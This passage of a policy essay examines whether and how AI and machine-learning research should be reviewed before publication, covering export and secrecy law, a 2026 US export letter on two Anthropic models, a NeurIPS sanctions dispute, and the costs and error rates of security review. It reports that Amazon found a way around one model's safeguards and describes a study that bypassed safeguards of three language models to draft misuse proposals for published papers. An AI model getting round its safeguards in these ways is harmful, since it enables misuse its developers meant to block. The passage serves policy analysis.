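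Contracts give the government more control. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the work without approval, unless it is already public or the contracting officer has agreed in writing that the work is fundamental research. People who take jobs with access to secrets also sign agreements to submit what they later write for review, and the Supreme Court upheld the CIA's agreement in 1980.

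The law on model weights is less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, the rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

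Someone who posts model weights for anyone to download can argue that the weights are published software. It is unclear whether the weights are also speech. The Bernstein judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way.

### Australia, Europe and China

Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 applies directly to publication. The country's Defence and Strategic Goods List has one part for military items and another for dual-use items. Anyone who publishes technology from the military part without prior approval can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Authors may publish listed dual-use technology without approval, but the defence minister can forbid a particular publication that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. The original Act would have required permits for dual-use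 publications too, but Parliament narrowed it in 2015 after researchers objected.

Whether researchers need approval to publish work like the truck patch can then depend on whether they designed it for military use. The military part of the list includes coatings and treatments that make equipment harder to detect, if someone has specially designed them for military use. A pattern that hides any truck from a public detector probably doesn't qualify. If the researchers had designed the same kind of pattern for an army's trucks, they might need approval to publish it. Australian authors therefore have some reason to describe their work as civilian, as they would under the sample veto rule from Sahoo and colleagues.

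In 2024 Australia also made it an offence to supply listed technology to some foreign people inside the country without a permit, with an exemption for fundamental research. Like the American rule on deemed exports, this control depends on who receives the technology.

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 forbids ministers to restrict ordinary scientific communication or the publication of information unless the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be.

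In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 requires authorisation to export listed dual-use technology, including by sending it electronically. It exempts basic scientific research and information "in the public domain", meaning information that "has been made available" without restrictions. A new result isn't public until someone publishes it, so an official can argue that the author needs authorisation to send it abroad for publication. The exemption for basic research doesn't cover work aimed mainly at a practical goal. The Dutch government relied on an earlier version of these rules when it demanded a licence for the bird flu paper. Most machine learning papers aren't affected because they contain no listed technology.

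China combines export controls with secrecy law. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data, and applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives controlled items to a foreign one, even inside China. The law on state secrets, as revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain secrets and requires state bodies and other organisations to check information before they make it public. For a Chinese public university, this requirement is closer to a compulsory review before publication than anything in American law. But the reviewer looks for state secrets, and might approve a paper describing a dangerous method that isn't a state secret.

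### Two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American government used export law in a new way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

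Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards, which would give users Mythos's ability to attack computer systems. Anthropic called the methods simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The reason given in Lutnick's letter was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

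Commerce has long sent companies private letters of this kind, known as "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment. A ban on all foreigners was unprecedented.

The legal basis was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but not the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat showing someone the program as a deemed export. In January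 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Lawfare takes as a sign that the existing law didn't cover it.

On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June a second letter let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

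The control applied to two models and didn't stop anyone from publishing a paper about them. But counting remote use as an export would affect one of the safer ways to release research. The truck patch group, for example, could keep its code on its own server and let outside developers test their detectors there. Under the reading Commerce adopted in June, it might need a licence for every foreign developer, but it could avoid that requirement by posting the code publicly.

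### The review framework that few people have read

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models. According to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and secret tests of the model's ability to attack computers determine whether the review covers it. The order states that it gives no authority for compulsory licences or clearance, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

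Companies may still find it hard to refuse. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement a long-term default.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials gave others a preview but largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and it seems to have remained unpublished in early December. Bills to make evaluation compulsory had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety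 Requirements*.

On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have independent board committees check their compliance by the end of January.

Both arrangements concern models and the companies that make them, so a university group that publishes a new method has nothing to submit. If the group plans to post the weights of a model that can attack computers, it can't look up whether the framework covers that model, because the tests are secret and the rules are unpublished.

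### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

In March 2026 the NeurIPS conference set off the year's only dispute over who could submit papers. It announced in its handbook that it could not accept work from anyone on an American sanctions list, or from anyone it reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with a listed organisation. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, counted 873 Chinese entities on the list. Reuters reported that the rule effectively barred the technology companies Huawei and SMIC. NeurIPS, whose foundation is based in California, said it had to comply with American law.

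On 25 March the China Computer Federation told researchers not to submit papers or do any work for NeurIPS, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. Two more Chinese societies protested the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped paying for travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers as qualifying results in its funding programmes.

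NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, changed the text, and said it welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The word "compliant" leaves some doubt about who may still be barred.

The rule applied to people and institutions, so it would have excluded a harmless paper on medical scans from a listed company but admitted the truck patch paper from anyone not on the list. It may also have gone further than the law requires. The main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", and in 2004, after the engineering society IEEE had stopped editing papers from Iran, the Treasury ruled that peer review and editing needed no licence. But that ruling concerned a sanctioned country, and a conference that deals with a listed company may have less protection.

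The boycott worked within days. A conference could expect the same response if it adopted a security review that affected Chinese authors in a similar way, even unintentionally.

### Should funded researchers need a waiver to publish code?

*How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, by Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis in The National Interest, proposes that the president bar federally funded researchers, contractors and grantees from publishing or sharing code for advanced algorithms with potential combat uses unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a waiver. They are most concerned about programs that coordinate swarms of machines and could automate every step from finding a target to attacking it. Registered American developers could still exchange ideas in a closed government forum. They expect the policy to at least slow adversaries and give American and allied forces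 time to adapt.

The control would apply to code, and to researchers because of who funds them. It would contradict NSDD-189, which allows only classification or a statute to restrict federally funded fundamental research, but a president could amend that directive in the same order. BIS couldn't treat the waiver as an export licence, because its rules don't cover published code, so the order would have to work as a condition of funding.

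Researchers who accept such a limit on publication lose the exclusion for fundamental research, so a laboratory might need licences before its foreign students could work on the code. Universities would probably turn down some grants to avoid this.

The constitutional problem is more serious. In 1991 Stanford University challenged a clause in a government contract for artificial heart research that let officials block publication of preliminary results. A federal judge struck the clause down as too vague and as an unlawful restraint, even though the government was funding the work. "Potential combat uses" is at least as vague, since it could describe most research on object detection. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. An order covering everything a "federally funded researcher" writes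 could break that rule whenever a professor published code that someone else had paid for.

Castro argues more broadly in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that pre-approval of information is censorship. He says that AI models are information products, more like publications than medicines, and that American law normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. He adds that even the narrow practice of reviewing books written by former security officials has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts. Castro is writing about commercial models, but his argument is stronger for papers, which are plainly speech.

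The censorship objection is weaker against a narrow rule for code the government has paid for. Researchers who dislike the rule can look for other funding, and punishing someone after publication doesn't stop an army from using code it has already downloaded. But a funding condition can still be censorship if most of a field depends on public grants, and the Stanford ruling shows that a court may treat it that way.

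A waiver would have a better chance in court if it covered only code written under the grant, not the paper, and only the types of program on a short published list, such as those that guide a swarm to a target. BIS would have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and go to court itself to refuse permission. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft law with a similar safeguard for AI models, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt one.

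Even in this form, the waiver would not cover companies that pay for their own research, and a capable reader could try to rebuild the code from the paper. The waiver would also depend on how BIS used its discretion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, restricted two models without a published standard, a fixed deadline or a hearing. The judges found much the same faults in the scheme that stopped Bernstein.

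## What would review cost open science, and could it find the dangerous papers?

Even a review that survived in court would burden researchers, and it would be justified only if it found papers that really are dangerous. There is little direct evidence about how large the burden would be or whether review would find those papers. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) called for closer study of the harm that reduced openness does, but nobody seems to have measured it for machine learning since. Any estimate of that harm has to rely on arguments, anecdotes and a few figures.

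### What would researchers lose?

Delay is the easiest harm to estimate. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, and the bird flu papers were delayed by about half a year. Machine learning moves fast partly because authors don't wait to publish. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes preprint archives such as arXiv as crucial to how AI researchers share ideas. A month's wait matters little to an author who has no competitors, but an author with a close rival can lose credit for the work. Everyone who would have built on the paper has to wait too.

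If a panel holds back code, other researchers find it harder to check the results. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, give such checking as one of the main reasons for the field's openness, along with spreading the benefits of research widely. Later teams broke many defences against adversarial examples that had looked sound, and such checks take longer without code. Researchers already face part of this difficulty because few laboratories release everything, but Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that current habits don't justify reducing openness further.

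Withholding an attack also leaves fewer people working on a defence. For adversarial examples, the extra work on defences brought only modest protection, but it may bring more in other areas. In *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, Léveillé (2019) reports from nearly ten years of developing AI for American defence programmes that research suffered where the rules restricted outside collaboration. The article also mentions a common belief that Apple fell behind in AI because it kept its research closed. These are anecdotes, and Apple may have lagged for other reasons.

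Managed access favours people the authors already know or can easily look up. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers who share sensitive models have had to work out for themselves whether an applicant is malicious, often by searching Google. A student at a little-known university may fail a check that a well-published professor would pass. Yet outsiders sometimes do excellent work, such as the team of undergraduates Léveillé cites, who beat Google researchers on a benchmark test. Ovadya and Whittlestone want someone to fund a shared vetting system, which would help if applicants could prove themselves once and then use material from many groups.

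Whoever withholds a result can still use it. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that a few wealthy research groups and nations could gain disproportionate control over advances in AI. They think well-established procedures would reduce this danger, because a laboratory could no longer use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping an advance to itself. But companies have become more secretive without any security review. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), described the leading developers as highly open. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. A review would add to a concentration of power that has other causes, and its share of the effect would be hard to measure.

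Self-censorship is the hardest harm to measure because nobody records the papers that researchers decide not to write. Some researchers might drop a topic to avoid the panel, and others might keep it but change the wording. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a June 2026 post on a statistics blog, argues that once a check becomes part of peer review, authors start to work towards whatever it rewards. Under a security check, they could learn to leave out any mention of drones, weapons or misuse.

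Leaving some possible misuses out of a paper may be useful. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts people to a harmful possibility they had overlooked, such as using a cloned voice in a telephone scam. But they also note that telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public starts to worry. An author who doesn't mention the scam avoids giving criminals the idea but also fails to warn the companies.

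### The case for openness, even in defence research

Léveillé argues that even the Pentagon should publish many of its own algorithms and datasets, because most progress in AI comes from a large public community of academics, companies and individuals, and a secret government team is unlikely to get far ahead of it. By contrast, only a few well-funded militaries develop technologies such as hypersonic missiles.

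As evidence, Léveillé points to public contests in which the best teams finish close together. In the 2017 round of ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs, 29 of 38 entries classified more than 95% of the images correctly. In a contest to fool an image classifier, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. Léveillé calls this clustering the "AI competition hypothesis" and concludes that a rival such as Russia or China would gain little from the Pentagon's algorithms, because the public ones are nearly as good. Léveillé also concludes that if the Pentagon let outsiders attack its algorithms, their attacks would be about as strong as an enemy's, so it could fix the weaknesses first.

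Datasets are more sensitive, since a military dataset may show people at a much lower resolution than ordinary photographs do. Léveillé would still release some of them, perhaps in part or slightly altered, to attract researchers to military problems. An enemy with the data and the algorithm would still have to adapt them to its own hardware and way of fighting. It is the intended military use of a technology that should be hidden.

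The argument is good for major powers and general methods, but the contests don't support all the conclusions Léveillé draws from them. Entrants often shared their code and trained models, which may be why their scores were close, so the results don't show how close secretive teams would be. A high average score on photographs also gives little information about a specific weakness, such as a pattern that hides trucks from one army's detector. And few organisations can now afford to train the largest models, so there are far fewer near-equal competitors at that scale.

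Léveillé also concedes that performance varies widely among weaker competitors. These include armed forces with a few programmers and no research programme, which would gain more from published code than Russia or China would.

### When does an exception make sense?

The argument for exceptions to open publication starts from the fact that released research can't be taken back. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to mean that once a technology becomes easier to obtain and use, this generally can't be reversed. In their account, before a research result is regularly misused, people who want to do harm must know about it, be able to turn it into something usable, and find it worth using.

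Most of the protection may come from the middle step. When Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video as it plays, had existed for three years. Its inventors had not shared their code, and nobody had made it into a product that was easy to misuse. By contrast, only people with technical skills could make realistic computer-generated faces for more than a year, but then websites appeared that produced one for any visitor. Someone setting up a fake account no longer had to steal a real person's photograph, which a reverse image search might find.

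A panel that wrongly withholds code can release it six months later, but it can't undo a release. That is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is serious, but it isn't enough to justify withholding a paper. Nobody can rule out misuse of any paper, so the same reasoning would justify holding back the whole field's work.

Bostrom worries instead that sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about what a system can do might make the race to build advanced AI closer. A developer in a very close race might lose if it used any safety method that slowed it down. He still thinks the short-term effects of openness are mostly good for society, and that openness about safety measures and developers' goals is probably good in the long term too. His argument could justify secrecy about results that help the leading companies catch up with one another, but it gives no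 reason to restrict a university's truck patch.

Some of the disagreement is about the future. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that if much more harmful systems are likely soon, the field should practise review before it badly needs it. In 2019 it was a guess that such systems were coming, but researchers have since published dozens of papers on AI agents that attack computers, so the case for practising is stronger. It supports small trials more than a system covering every paper, because a trial can show whether reviewers can pick out the dangerous papers.

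### Ten dangerous papers among 25,000

Suppose a conference receives 25,000 submissions, close to the 24,661 that ICML (2026) reported for its main track. Suppose also that 10 are dangerous, and that triage, a quick first reading, catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

Triage then finds 8 dangerous papers, misses 2 and flags about 500 harmless ones (2% of 24,990). Only about one flagged paper in 63 is dangerous. These error rates would be very good for a difficult judgement, but there are so many harmless papers that even 2% of them far outnumbers the dangerous ones.

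A panel now reads the 508 flagged papers more carefully. If it keeps 90% of the dangerous papers and 5% of the harmless ones, it ends up restricting about 7 dangerous papers and 25 harmless ones. In general, the share of restricted papers that are dangerous is

$$\frac{D\,s}{D\,s + (N-D)\,f}$$

where $N$ is the number of submissions, $D$ is how many of them are dangerous, $s$ is the share of dangerous papers that get caught at both stages (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), and $f$ is the share of harmless papers that both stages wrongly keep (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). Here the result is 7.2/32.2, or 22%.

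Nobody knows how many dangerous papers a conference receives, so that number is the most useful assumption to vary. The error rates are the same in every row.

| Dangerous papers among 25,000 | Papers the panel must read | Dangerous papers restricted | Harmless papers restricted | Share of restricted papers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 0.7 | 25 | 3% |
| 10 | 508 | 7.2 | 25 | 22% |
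| 100 | 578 | 72 | 25 | 74% |

The panel would do almost the same amount of work and restrict almost the same number of harmless papers whether the conference received 100 dangerous papers or one. If it received 100, about three in four of the papers the panel restricted would be dangerous. If it received only one, the panel would restrict 25 harmless papers for a 72% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

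The panel's workload depends mainly on how often triage flags harmless papers. If that rate rose from 2% to 10%, the panel would have about 2,500 papers to read and would wrongly restrict 125. The number of dangerous papers that get through review depends mainly on how many of them triage flags, because the panel never sees the others.

The example also assumes that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to those made in triage. If triage flags papers because they mention drones, and the panel also finds drones alarming, it might restrict 20% of the harmless papers it reviews instead of 5%. It would then wrongly restrict 100 papers, and only 7% of the papers it restricted would be dangerous.

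On these figures, if each flagged paper waits 30 days for the panel, about 500 harmless papers would be delayed by a total of about 15,000 days, or nearly six years for each of the roughly 7 dangerous papers the panel restricts. No single researcher would lose years, because the delays overlap and researchers can do other work meanwhile. But each of the 500 groups would publish a month later.

### Could the reviewers cope?

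Conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The organisers had to recruit more reviewers with little experience, and they warn that even experienced ones may struggle with new topics. The Computer Vision Foundation (2026) counted 16,092 submissions to its main conference in 2026, up 24% in a year. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that ICML's pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than its submissions. An area chair who oversaw the review of 16 ICML papers that year writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that it was hard to find the time.

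The security panel might have enough people. NeurIPS (2025) had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers. If three ethics reviewers read each of the 508 flagged papers, each would read two or three. But few ethics reviewers will know what an army's detectors can do, and triage would still depend on the technical reviewers, who are already overworked.

Even competent reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2021 the committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 38%, so the real committees did only somewhat better than chance.

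Those experiments tested judgements of scientific quality, which reviewers practise every year. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on judgements of danger. Reviewers could agree more about a printable pattern that hides military vehicles and less about a general method, where they have to imagine what someone else might do with it.

A conference could ask two people to triage each paper. If their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to flag a paper would send the panel about 10 harmless papers instead of 500, but only 6 of the 10 dangerous ones instead of 8. Requiring just one flag would send it nearly all 10 dangerous papers and about 990 harmless ones. In practice, people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so neither rule would change the results this much.

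Persistent authors could also keep arguing until a panel gives in. NeurIPS found that some reviewers in 2025 raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, but stayed silent or critical in private. Authors who face a security restriction have even more reason to persist.

### Could language models do the sorting?

With so many submissions, reviewers may want to use a language model for triage. The best evidence on this is *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 51 recent papers on language processing that seemed easy to misuse, from five areas including bias, text generation and information retrieval. They then bypassed the safeguards of three models from 2025 and had each model write one proposal per paper for misusing the paper's data, methods or tools.

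The models produced a proposal for every paper. One proposal turned a tool that researchers had built to measure bias in language models into a means of covert manipulation. Each model then scored all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. The table shows the average overall scores.

| Model acting as judge | Proposals by GPT-4.1 | Proposals by Grok-3 | Proposals by Gemini-2.5-pro |
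|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

Suppose a conference flagged every paper whose proposal scored 4 or more. If GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the proposals, the conference would flag all 51 papers, because the lowest score GPT-4.1 gave its own proposals was 4.33. Gemini gave the same proposals an average of 3.65 and a low of 2.67. The number of flagged papers would depend heavily on which model the conference used as the judge.

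Hashemi and colleagues suggest that the models may favour their own proposals, but the average scores give little support for this. GPT-4.1 rated Gemini's proposals above its own. The judges differed mainly in how strictly they scored, and also in how carefully they checked the proposals. When one proposal failed to name its dataset, Gemini and Grok identified the omission, while GPT-4.1 recorded the dataset as present.

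The judges' scores were closest on harmfulness and differed more on whether a proposal was feasible and sound. Feasibility and soundness matter more to a security reviewer, because almost anyone can think of a harmful use for a paper. No person scored the proposals or tried to carry one out, so it isn't clear which judge was most accurate.

The study also can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm, because the researchers picked only papers that looked easy to misuse. A better test would hide a few such papers among several hundred ordinary ones and compare the models' choices with those of security experts. Newer models may do better than the ones in the study. Until someone runs such a test, the 2% in the worked example is a guess. A model that can find a malicious use for any paper could easily flag most of the conference.

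Authors could learn to get past an automated filter too. The June 2026 blog post says any automated rule that decides where reviewers look can be gamed. It distinguishes simple checks, such as looking for invented citations, from attempts to judge a paper's quality by machine. Judging whether a paper is dangerous is much closer to judging its quality.

### Dangers that no single paper contains

Better reviewers would still miss some dangers because no single paper contains them. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of research become dangerous together. For example, one paper might present a method for making patterns that work on detectors not used to develop them, and another might study inks that keep their colour in sunlight. Neither paper would alarm a reviewer, but together they would solve two of the main problems with the truck patch.

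Research can also become dangerous so gradually that there is no obvious place to draw a line, as happened with adversarial examples. Current publishing habits make this worse. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML's organisers complain about authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme, which AI writing tools have made easier. The organisers want to discourage this for scientific reasons, but doing so would also help security reviewers, because one full paper is easier to assess than six fragments sent to six different people.

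In some fields, the ability that researchers are trying to improve is also what makes the work dangerous. Software that talks convincingly can comfort lonely people or manipulate them, and each improvement makes it better at both, so a reviewer can't separate the risky papers from the successful ones.

### Ways round a review

Finding a dangerous paper achieves nothing if it is already public. At ICML 2023, authors had posted over half of the submissions online before they saw their reviews. If dangerous papers are posted as early as the rest, fewer than 4 of the 7 that the panel finds would not yet be public when the panel decides. A university can act earlier, but only on papers by its own staff.

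Authors can also take a restricted paper elsewhere. Suppose each venue uses the same two-stage review, catches 72% of dangerous papers, and judges papers independently of the others. A dangerous paper would have a 28% chance of getting through the first venue, and a 63% chance of getting through at least one if the authors tried up to three. Venues could prevent this by sharing a list of restricted papers, though each would have to trust the others' decisions and keep the list secret.

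Other countries may not take part in reviews. If some researchers agree to hold back a line of work, those who ignore the agreement gain a competitive advantage, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem". The Chinese boycott of NeurIPS in 2026 showed how quickly a large group of researchers can threaten to leave a conference whose rules they reject.

Finally, someone else may make the same discovery. Léveillé argues that most AI secrets don't last long, citing the copy of GPT-2 that two outsiders put online about six months after OpenAI withheld the original.

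### Is a delay worth having?

Supporters of review can reply that it doesn't have to keep findings secret forever. Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 whether researchers should withhold or "merely delay" some findings. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that slowing the spread of a harmful technology could reduce the damage by giving defenders time to prepare, even if none of the ways around a review can be blocked.

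How much time they gain depends on how soon another group publishes the same thing. Suppose that a panel holds back some code for $T$ months, and that rediscovery takes $m$ months on average and is equally likely at any moment. The average length of protection is then

$$m\left(1 - e^{-T/m}\right)$$

and the chance that the protection lasts at least $t$ months (up to $T$) is $e^{-t/m}$. For a six-month delay, this gives:

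| Average time to rediscovery | Average protection | Chance of at least three months' protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.9 months | 22% |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 61% |
| 24 months | 5.3 months | 88% |

A six-month publication delay is a reasonable bet if a detector's owner needs three months to retrain it and other researchers would take about six months to rediscover the result. In a crowded area where rivals are two months behind, the delay will usually fail, and the authors may also lose credit for the result.

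Delay also makes a paper harder to misuse. While the code stays private, an attacker has to pay skilled people, who are in demand, to turn the paper into something that works. That deters pranksters and small criminal groups far more than it deters a state, so the benefit depends on who the likely attackers are.

### Which releases justify a review?

The case for review is strongest for ready-to-use releases, such as patterns for hiding military vehicles or a program that breaks into computers without expert help. Ovadya and Whittlestone call such releases "product hazards". Almost anyone can misuse them, and other scientists can usually check a paper without them. They are also easier to recognise than dangerous ideas because a reviewer can test what they do.

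Reviewing only such releases would improve the trade-off. Suppose the conference uses a few questions on the submission form to pick out 1,000 papers with releases of this kind on listed military topics, and that these include 6 of the 10 dangerous papers. Harmless papers in this group will look more suspicious than average, so suppose triage wrongly flags 20% of them instead of 2%. With the other rates unchanged, the panel would read about 204 papers instead of 508, and would restrict about 4 dangerous papers and 10 harmless ones. The conference would catch 3 fewer dangerous papers than before but wrongly restrict 15 fewer harmless ones, and most authors would only have to answer a few questions.

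Review also makes sense for the weights of models that very few groups can afford to train. Training an equivalent model is slow and expensive, so other groups are unlikely to produce one while release is delayed. But withholding weights leaves power with the few companies that have them, and outside researchers would need a fair way to apply for access.

Ordinary code is worth holding back if an attacker would need months to rewrite it and a particular defender can use those months. If a competent programmer or an AI agent could rebuild it from the paper in a week, restricting it mostly hurts students and people who want to check the results. Datasets also vary in how easy they are to replace. A set of street photographs has many substitutes, but a record of exactly which attacks get past a defence may have none.

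Papers that describe general methods are the worst candidates for review before publication because they are the most numerous and their uses are the hardest for reviewers to predict. Other researchers also depend on them most, and rival groups are often close to developing the same methods.

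## How could AI researchers and policymakers work together?

A conference that wants to review only ready-to-use releases on listed military topics needs both researchers and officials to help write the list. Researchers can tell what a release lets a reader do, but they seldom know what armies use or need, or what the law says. Officials may know those things but seldom know what a paper makes possible. The truck patch group, for example, knows that its pattern fools a public detector, but not whether any army depends on a similar detector. A defence official might know which detector a rival army has bought, but not that a pattern designed for one model often fails on another.

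### What does each side lack?

Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, draw on events they organised between 2022 and 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN's disarmament office. These included five workshops with graduate students and four roundtables with professors. Doctoral students said they needed a good deal of imagination to think of harmful uses for their work, since most university laboratories do basic research. The danger is easier to see in applied projects, such as a program for steering drone swarms that any army could download once it is posted on a public code site.

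Large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse and export control. But researchers have to contact it themselves, and junior ones often publish without doing so. Science and engineering degrees rarely cover the subject, though a few universities, such as New York University and Delft University of Technology, have started to teach it. Promotion committees don't reward caution. These observations come from conversations at events on the topic, so they don't show how common each problem is.

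*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that armed forces in many countries have said they lack the AI expertise to update their own rules. It also reports that defence officials led the first attempts at regulation with little scientific input. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human involvement, so it leaves out most of the weapons that armies have deployed.

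Bringing AI researchers and policymakers together is not enough by itself. For *Toward a Balanced Approach*, Seraphin and Miles interviewed twelve experts from industry and academia, many of whom had held senior posts in government or the military. The experts said that policy and military voices often overwhelm technical ones, and that debates about autonomous weapons mostly use theoretical examples instead of realistic missions. Discussing a drone that looks for trucks from 80 metres might help a conference sort its submissions in a way that discussing "AI that helps the enemy" would not.

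### What do researchers think of review?

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine percent agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review".

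Supporters of review should be careful with that figure because the survey described review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. It had no question about whether anyone should be able to stop a paper or whether a government should see it first. A researcher could agree with the statement and still oppose every restriction the truck patch panel might impose.

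Most respondents also favoured openness, but how much depended on what was being shared: 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model. These views fit well with a review that approves nearly all papers and concentrates on weights and other ready-to-use files.

Respondents had little trust in armed forces. On a scale from 0 to 3, those who worked in the United States rated their trust in the American military to use AI in the public interest at 0.73, whereas the American public had rated it at 1.56 a year earlier. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. Researchers would therefore probably cooperate more readily with a review if a scientific society ran it than if a defence ministry ran the same review.

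Their opposition to military work depended on its purpose. The averages below run from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

| Research for the military or intelligence agencies | Average view | Strongly opposed | Share of opponents who would do nothing if their employer took it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
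| Logistics | +0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Thirty-one percent of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Fewer would probably do so, since people risk nothing by saying it in a survey.

The results are now seven years old, and the people who answered had fewer citations and were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't. Industry attitudes have changed since then. Boulanin and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts, though some of their researchers may disagree with this. The same SIPRI report includes a poll of about 15 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society on the misuse of AI. Fourteen gave the highest rating for concern to political uses such as surveillance and deception, nine gave it to cyberattacks, and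 only one gave it to physical attacks. The poll didn't cover publication, but a list of review topics based on these ratings might not put hiding trucks near the top.

### The case for getting involved

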